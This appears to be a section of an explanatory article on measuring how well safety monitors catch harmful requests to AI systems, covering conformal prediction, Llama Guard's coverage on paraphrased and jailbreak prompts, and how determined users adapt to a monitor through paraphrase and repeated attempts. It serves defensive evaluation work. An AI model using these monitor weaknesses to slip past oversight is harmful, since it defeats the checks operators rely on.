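Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a classifier's outputs. In the version Leong describes, the operator first runs the classifier on labelled calibration inputs and records the probability it gave to each correct label. The operator then sets a cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities meet. For a new input, the method returns every label whose probability meets the cut-off, which may be "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The guarantee is that this set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time.

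The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely to occur in any order. Random draws from the same population are exchangeable. The guarantee also applies only on average over all inputs, so when harmful inputs are rare, it can hold even if the method misses every one of them.

An operator can guarantee a limit on the miss rate by calibrating on harmful inputs alone. With 99 of them, the operator flags any input that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest. If a new harmful input is exchangeable with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. But if a generator wrote the 99 inputs, exchangeability requires real harmful requests to come from the same population as generated ones, which the operator wanted to avoid assuming.

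In one of Leong's experiments, after calibration on harmless prompts only, the prediction sets for the classifier Llama Guard contained the correct label 89% of the time on similar prompts but only about 18% of the time on paraphrased harmful ones. A weighted version of the method can restore the guarantee under covariate shift if the operator knows how much more common each kind of input is in the target population than in the calibration data. Leong had to estimate those weights, and for three of the four classifiers nearly every weight fell to the minimum allowed, so the weighting had almost no effect. Compressing the classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% on a collection of real jailbreak prompts. This result is encouraging but carries no guarantee, partly because the labels changed along with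 the inputs.

### When people respond to the monitor

The methods so far assume that the monitor doesn't affect traffic, but people who want a harmful answer have a reason to react to the monitor. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. Here, the target population P\* becomes a function of the monitor, and retraining the monitor on new traffic changes the traffic again. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that is best for the population it produces if people respond only mildly, but it may never settle if they respond strongly.

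Liu describes the same concern at YouTube, where people who break the rules may upload more videos that the classifier finds hard to detect. The chance of a violation at each score then changes, and a sampling plan based on old labels selects the wrong videos for review. Liu suggests giving recent labels more weight and always including some random samples.

A monitor's miss rate can rise even if nobody learns to evade the monitor. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, 900 from casual users and 100 from determined ones. Many of the casual users then leave because the monitor keeps blocking them.

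| | Casual requests (5% missed) | Determined requests (60% missed) | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 900 | 100 | 10.5% |
| After many casual users leave | 100 | 100 | 32.5% |

An error rate measured before launch, or while the monitor runs without blocking anything, is based on requests from users who have had no reason to react to the monitor. Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment measured this kind of rate. The operator therefore needs to repeat the audit after the monitor starts blocking requests, and again after any major change to it.

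The overall miss rate can also be low when the monitor misses every request from the people who matter most. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests come from determined users, and the monitor misses all 10 and 5% of the others, its overall miss rate is about 6%. A random audit would seldom include any of those 10 requests, and past traffic contains no requests from determined users who have not yet tried.

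Determined users also try more than once. At a miss rate of 15%, ten independent attempts have an 80% chance of getting at least one request past the monitor, and a person can learn from each refusal. For these users, an operator needs tests in which skilled people try to get past the current monitor and adapt to its responses. The tests should measure how much time and skill it takes to succeed, which can't be calculated from a miss rate averaged over past traffic.
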